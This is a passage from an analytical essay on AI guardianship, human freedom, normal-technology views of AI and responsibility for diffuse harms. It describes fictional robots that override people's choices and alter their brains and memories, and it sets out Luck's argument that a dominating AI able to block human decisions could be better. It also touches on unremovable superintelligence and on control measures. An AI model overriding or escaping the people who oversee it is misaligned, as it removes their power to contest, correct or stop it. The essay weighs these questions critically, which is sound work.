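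Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes a guardian that works as designed. An inventor named Sledge, whose discoveries led to a terrible war, builds robots whose directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Because he distrusts people, he makes the directive impossible for anyone to change. The robots offer free service and soon run everything. They forbid people to drive or to handle tools that might cut them, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Sledge tries and fails to destroy the machine that controls them, and they remove his memories of it. The other main character tells the robots he is happy so that they will not operate on him too.

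The robots sincerely intend that people come to no harm, but their idea of harm includes every cut finger and leaves out the loss of freedom and purpose. A better definition would have helped, but Sledge did more damage by preventing people from revising the directive. If they had still been able to revise it, they could have corrected it after the first week. The story shows that nobody can assess a guardian by its concern for people alone, though as fiction it gives no evidence of how a real guardian would behave.

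### Whether a friendly guardian would still be a master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a guardian with a much better idea of harm would make people unfree. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests of those affected, as they see them. People are dominated even if the holder never uses this power, just as a dog allowed to run anywhere in the house is still under its owner's control.

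Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for people's good. On Pettit's account, laws are compatible with freedom because citizens can contest them and, as a last resort, remove the government. They could not remove a superintelligence that was able to defeat any attempt to limit its power. Even if the system asked people what they wanted and did it, they would not be free, because it could stop asking. The same is true if it never wanted to harm anyone but could do so if it did want to. Sparrow allows that people might stay free if the system's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and fears that fixed aims might turn out to be the wrong ones. He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

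Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in people's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many people will find hard to accept. Luck questions whether people should want as much freedom as possible. In Luck's example, a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, plans to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A friendly system that could never act against human interests would have to allow this, while one that dominated people could prevent it. Luck thinks the second system is better, and that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

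Luck uses parents as an everyday example, because taking away their power to interfere in their children's choices would harm the children more than it would free them. But children grow up and leave, and Luck does not claim that adults need a guardian for the same reasons.

The reply convincingly answers the view that domination is always worse than the alternative. Many people would reasonably accept some loss of freedom if a guardian would prevent a war that would otherwise kill billions. But the reply is a much weaker argument for building such a guardian, because Luck assumes an agent that interferes only when interference is right, and admits to having little confidence that a friendly AI would meet that standard. Believers take goodness to be part of the definition of God, whereas a company would have to train it into an AI system.

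Domination is also possible when people keep control of the system. If a government can switch its superintelligence off whenever it likes, the system does not dominate the government, but the government may dominate everybody else. To avoid both kinds of domination, the people affected would need a way to contest what the system does, through courts, elections or independent bodies with real access to it, and a way to stop it if they lose confidence in it. A guardian that only refuses orders meets these conditions better than one that rules, because people can overrule or replace it.

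Someone also has to choose the guardian's aims. At present that would be a developer, much as Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution. A vote would be fairer, but somebody would have to decide who may vote, how to protect minorities and when a later vote could change the result. Asking the guardian to settle these questions would only hide the choice, since its answer would depend on the aims it already had. A guardian may relieve people of many later decisions, but they would still have to make this first one, and a mistake in it could be the hardest to undo.

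### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that most of this discussion starts from a confused idea, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools, and that in this sense modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors. In their view, power is what matters, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and a system can become more capable without anyone giving it more power.

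They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the computer. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, because speed usually matters less and chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

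The debate depends largely on how many tasks resemble chess. If most important decisions do, "people working with AI" would in practice mean that AI decides and a person signs the result. The newer persuasion trials are some evidence against the prediction, because AI outperformed both elite debaters and professional charity canvassers. But the participants lost nothing by changing an opinion, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already remarked that people often give to charity of their own accord. No trial has tested whether AI is better than humans at persuading people to do something that would seriously harm them.

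Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep control through methods that fall between trusting a system completely and checking everything it does. Engineers can install circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a limit, give it only the permissions it needs, and make its actions reversible. Auditors can examine it before and during use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of this work, and think companies will mostly pay for it because badly controlled AI is too unreliable to be profitable. They want regulation where the market fails, as it did with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product.

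They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than refusals do. Screening orders of dangerous biological materials also protects people better than refusals. They also argue that AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Project Glasswing supports this only in part, because its partners found flaws far faster than anyone fixed them.

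If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the modest claim about human decisions is better supported than under any other view, but the decisions are spread among many more people. A developer's choice to release a model would matter less than what thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries let it do. People would still not be safe by default, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm from inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press as people and organisations use AI in their own interests. Their analysis excludes military AI, which leaves out some of the gravest cases.

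Their view also creates a problem for governments that do not know which side is right, because a measure that helps in one case may do damage in the other.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, early warning and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Open models and many competing developers | Helps defenders and spreads power | May spread something nobody can control |
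| Licences or bans that keep powerful AI with a few | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | May be necessary |

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the first row without reservation and the second with caution, while governments stay ready to change course. They call the general approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from unpredictable shocks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they later added that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

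Critics doubt the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could affect society gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it, so slow adoption does not show that AI is normal. This objection is fair, but it gives no positive reason to expect AI to depart from the pattern of earlier technologies. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the normal-technology case against some kinds of regulation does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Slow adoption so far fits the view that AI is normal technology, but the attacks by test agents in 2026 fit it less well, because those agents harmed real organisations before anyone had approved them for important work.

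### Who answers for harm that nobody intended

If outcomes depend on decisions, somebody should be responsible for them. Mekelberg asks who would answer for a lethal mistake by an autonomous weapon: the programmer, the commander, the manufacturer, the political leadership or society as a whole. When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, a difficulty the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980.

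People can avoid blame more easily by treating AI either as a neutral tool or as an autonomous agent. An article from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, observes that the neutrality thesis seems to absolve inventors, since it holds that only users do harm. An opinion piece in The Contrarian argues that talk of autonomous AI lets a company present its own failure as the act of a mysterious creature. It applies this to the attack on Hugging Face and asks why OpenAI's security was so lax. The question is fair, but the agents' behaviour may still have been important. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog gets out and bites a child, he is responsible even though the dog acted by itself.

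The usual test of causation, whether the harm would have happened anyway, can also fail when many parties contribute to the harm. Suppose a patient dies because a hospital's AI system recommended a fatal dose. The developer had skipped a test, the hospital had cut its pharmacists, the regulator had postponed an inspection and the supplier had delayed an update. If at least two of these four precautions were needed to save the patient, each organisation can truthfully say that its own would have made no difference, so by that test none of them caused her death.

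Under a better test that some legal scholars use for such cases, an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. Any three of the four failures were enough to kill the patient, but two were not. Each failure was therefore a necessary part of a fatal set of three, so all four organisations contributed to her death. The law can then let her family claim full compensation from any one of them and leave that organisation to recover shares from the others. How much blame each deserves is a separate question that depends on what it knew and could reasonably have done.

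Legal liability works for a death with a date and a victim, but badly for the gradual loss of human influence, where no single event gives anyone grounds to sue and most contributors have behaved reasonably. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in an unjust structure share responsibility for changing it even if they deserve no blame, and that those with more power to change it have to do more. If competition pushes hospitals to stop setting aside days when staff work without AI, a single hospital can do little about it. The insurers that send patients to the cheapest provider could pay for those days, and a regulator could require them of every hospital.
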